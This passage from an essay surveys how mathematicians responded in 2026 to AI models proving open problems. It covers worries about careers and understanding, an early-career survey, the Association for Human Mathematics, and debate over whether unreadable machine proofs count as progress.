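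Litt imagines how progress might stall if universities went on rewarding solutions anyway. His story starts from trends he could already see in August 2026. The number of combinatorics papers was rising steeply, while MathOverflow, a website where mathematicians answer each other's research questions, was getting fewer questions and answers. Different groups were also solving the same problems. Three groups produced very similar proofs of a conjecture by Uriel Feige at almost the same time, and two of them said that AI had found theirs.

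In Litt's version of 2027, the best career strategy is "playing the slot machine for conjectures". A researcher asks a model to pick problems, solve them and check the answers, and publishes several short papers a day that nobody reads, including the author. Talking about unfinished work becomes dangerous because anyone with a model can complete it from a few key ideas. Several of his colleagues had already told him they would no longer discuss their unfinished work. By 2028, models cheaply translate old papers into formal proofs and repair many errors, but the formal proofs differ from the written ones, so mathematicians can trust the papers' statements more than their ideas. From 2029, models also build theories and pose conjectures, and it is unclear who engages with the results or how anyone trains new mathematicians.

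Duplicated work doesn't distort Binder's figures, because he counts each problem once. The story is still a useful warning about those figures, because his count would keep rising throughout it. The story also depends on what counts as progress. If models pose the questions, build the theories and prove the theorems, mathematics stalls only in the sense that people have stopped learning it.

### What the new proofs could make possible

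Three days after the October release, Aaronson said he knew of no direct practical implications of the results. The new method for the Fourier transform, a calculation central to signal processing, takes about n(log n)^0.9999999999999 steps instead of n log n, "give or take some 9's". For a billion data points, the smaller exponent saves about one step in three trillion. But he considers immediate practical use a poor way to judge mathematics. He has no doubt that if mathematicians came to understand the clever ideas in all 372 results, they would use them to do new things, some of them practical.

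Like DeMillo and Lipton, Aaronson expects the benefits to come through people who understand the ideas, and he gives this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre. He makes an exception for anybody happy to let AI models do the understanding and applying as well. He differs from DeMillo and Lipton mostly over whether people will manage to extract the ideas.

Early reports are mixed on whether people can understand these proofs. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University on a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Dana Moshkovitz told Aaronson that the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture read as if its writer were on psychedelics, and that it was impossible to read without AI help.

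With that help, though, Moshkovitz made progress on the first night. GPT-6 Astra gathered claims scattered across the paper into a clear statement of what one central component does. Moshkovitz could soon tell that the proof relies on a completely new error-correcting code with a strange recursive construction, and concluded that "there's a lot for us to learn from the aliens". She still suspects that a proof with a more natural code exists. Her suspicion is mild evidence against Terence Tao's worry, reported by DeMillo and Lipton, that undigested machine proofs discourage people from looking for better ones.

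Researchers can sometimes learn something from the answer before anyone understands the proof. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation on its quantum bits if it could look things up in a suitable table of ordinary yes-or-no answers. Most experts thought it couldn't. OpenAI's model proved that it can, so researchers can stop looking for a proof that it's impossible.

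Michael Freedman, who won a Fields Medal for work on four-dimensional shapes, is more enthusiastic. In *Mathematicians*, Freedman (2026) advises colleagues to have the models teach them everything about a problem and to push the models until they get stuck. He considers a problem too easy if a model solves it by itself. He thinks people should leave the loose ends to AI and work on the largest questions, looking for special cases where they can make progress.

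Freedman sees a risk in this, which he illustrates with a remark by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, who stopped working on P versus NP when he realised that no test could distinguish working on it from doing nothing. Freedman's remedy is a shared workspace where mathematicians would give their ideas to AI models, which would pass useful ones on to others with an acknowledgement. Each idea would get a score for how much it helped, which could support a job application. This would reward something much closer to Bessis's definitions than a count of theorems does. Mathematicians would also have to let AI companies train on all their inputs and accept that others may finish their work first.

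Freedman's advice to learn from the models has held up better than the advice to stay ahead of them. On 14 November he listed the Riemann hypothesis among the intractable problems people should think about, and six days later Alpöge published the proof.

### Who decides which mathematics matters

Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026) that mathematicians should stop trying to stay ahead of AI. The essay appeared on Aaronson's blog two days after Binder's post. He writes that proving a hard theorem used to settle most questions about its significance, so mathematicians rarely had to defend their taste openly. Now that machines can produce proofs in bulk, he argues, deciding which questions are worth asking becomes a central part of the job. AI can help explore the options, but in his view it can't decide what matters to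 people.

Braverman says that moving the goalposts, as outsiders may call this, is the mathematicians' job. If somebody discovered how to make gold, nobody would blame appraisers for lowering its price the same day. Likewise, the value of a theorem with no practical use was always a human judgment, and people may revise it when proofs become easy to produce.

If Braverman's analogy holds, Binder's ranking by mentions reflects what solutions used to be worth. It remains a good guide to what people wanted to know, but they may not value the next hundred solutions as highly as the last hundred. The analogy is imperfect, because appraisers follow a market, whereas mathematicians would be setting the value of their own work and could be tempted to prize whatever machines can't yet do. Braverman argues that society has its own reasons to support mathematicians, because people need mathematical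 judgment to stay in charge of machines that do most of the thinking. He estimates that the United States has roughly 8,000 academic research mathematicians, so supporting them would be cheap.

Some mathematicians have gone further and refused to take part. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) announced its founding in September, aiming to protect mathematics "from the jaws of AI companies". Members promise not to work with those companies or publish text that AI models wrote, and they can make a third promise to do research without AI. The association had 808 members in early October (Association for Human Mathematics, *Members*). By 21 October it had 1,008, of whom 654 had made the third promise (Actu Alt Plus, *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI*, 2026).

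In its *Statements* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics responded to the October release by rejecting OpenAI's claim to have advanced the subject and calling the release "a demonstration of power". It added, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson reported that people widely mocked this sentence on social media, and he imagined the English mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested all those bizarre identities. Aaronson rejected the idea that companies should leave open problems alone because it serves mathematicians' careers without any argument that it serves the public, it violates the principle that anyone may try to solve a problem, and nobody could enforce it.

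Those are good answers to that sentence, but the Association for Human Mathematics makes a better argument on its home page. It says that progress requires human expertise, which people develop through writing and careful thinking, and that automated production undermines this. If so, the public does have an interest in how mathematicians work. The association also says that OpenAI's outside advisers had opposed testing advanced problems on unreleased models, while Aaronson says that OpenAI published on their recommendation. Both can be true if the advisers disliked the testing but preferred that the company publish what it had found.

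Most of the early responses in Proofs and Prompts were mixed. Wilton wrote that the release would be "a great way" to destroy the mathematical community, but also cared a lot about more than a dozen of the solved problems. Nicholas Williams insisted that the goal must always be human understanding, and was sad that solving problems would no longer distinguish mathematicians. Roman Sauer wants mathematicians to "radically expand" their idea of what they do, rather than retreat, as some do, to whatever seems distinctively human. Henry Bradford worried most about whether young people would still have a reason to spend years learning the craft.

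*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) supports Bradford's worry. The survey collected anonymous answers from graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports the main figures, and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* adds the figure on jobs.

| Survey of early-career mathematicians | Result |
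|---|---|
| Replies | 268 |
| Less willing to stay in academic mathematics | nearly 70% |
| Less motivated because of the pace of AI | over 75% |
| Expect more difficulty getting an academic post | 76.3% |
| Dislike using AI, among those who use it in research | over half |
| Pay $200 a month for the top ChatGPT subscription | about 17% |

The three authors, all at MIT, had planned a small questionnaire for their own department, but it spread. Worried people were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages may be too high for young mathematicians in general. On the other hand, the answers were collected before the Riemann proof, and worry may have grown since. The survey also helps explain why so many people use a tool they dislike. According to DeepTech, they pay for it mostly because they fear falling behind in the race to publish, much as Litt's story begins.

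### True theorems or human understanding

Nearly everyone in this argument says that the purpose of mathematics is understanding. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a statement by mathematicians on how the field should respond to AI, lists understanding, clarity and judgment among the products of mathematics, alongside results. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026), who co-wrote the declaration, calls expanding human understanding the primary goal. Binder says much the same. They disagree about what to call a true theorem that nobody understands. Aaronson considers 6 October one of the biggest days in mathematical history, although hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs. DeMillo and Lipton hold that an unreadable proof does not function as a proof.

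*How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture* (Abramov, 2026) describes an almost pure example of a solved problem whose proof few people understand. Dan Abramov, a programmer and self-described "math noob", asked Claude to choose an open problem and spent a month of free time getting models to solve it. The conjecture says that if ab = cd, the four numbers have shared factors such that a = ef, b = gh, c = eg and d = fh. This is easy for ordinary whole numbers. For example, if 6 × 10 = 4 × 15, then e = 2, f = 3, g = 2 and h = 5 work. John Conway conjectured it for a number system that includes infinitely large whole numbers. The proof passed Lean, and a few people who know the field thought the statement looked right. The result is a new true theorem, but it adds very little understanding until a mathematician reads the proof.

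Evidence can't settle which of the two we ought to want, but it can show how often one leads to the other. An AI solution to Erdős problem 1196 is encouraging. Its proof gives each power of a prime p the weight log p and every other number the weight 0, as in the formula linking primes to the zeta function. These weights looked unmotivated at first, but the weights of a number's divisors always add up to its logarithm. For 12, the divisors 2, 4 and 3 contribute log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12. This removed the difficulty in the usual approach, and it may simplify other uses of probability in number theory, which Tao has long suspected are needlessly complicated. The unit distance result is also encouraging, since Will Sawin improved it soon after OpenAI announced it.

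The Riemann proof, which nobody yet fully understands, is the clearest case on the other side so far. Later papers will show whether people come to understand it. A paper that only cites the theorem, as a user of Miller's test might, needs only the result, but a shorter proof, a textbook chapter or a new result by the same method would show that people had learned something from the proof. Counting these for each of Binder's 88 AI-assisted solutions would measure what people learned, which his tally leaves out. It is too early to expect many, since the October papers are two months old and other mathematicians needed about three years to write out Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture in full.
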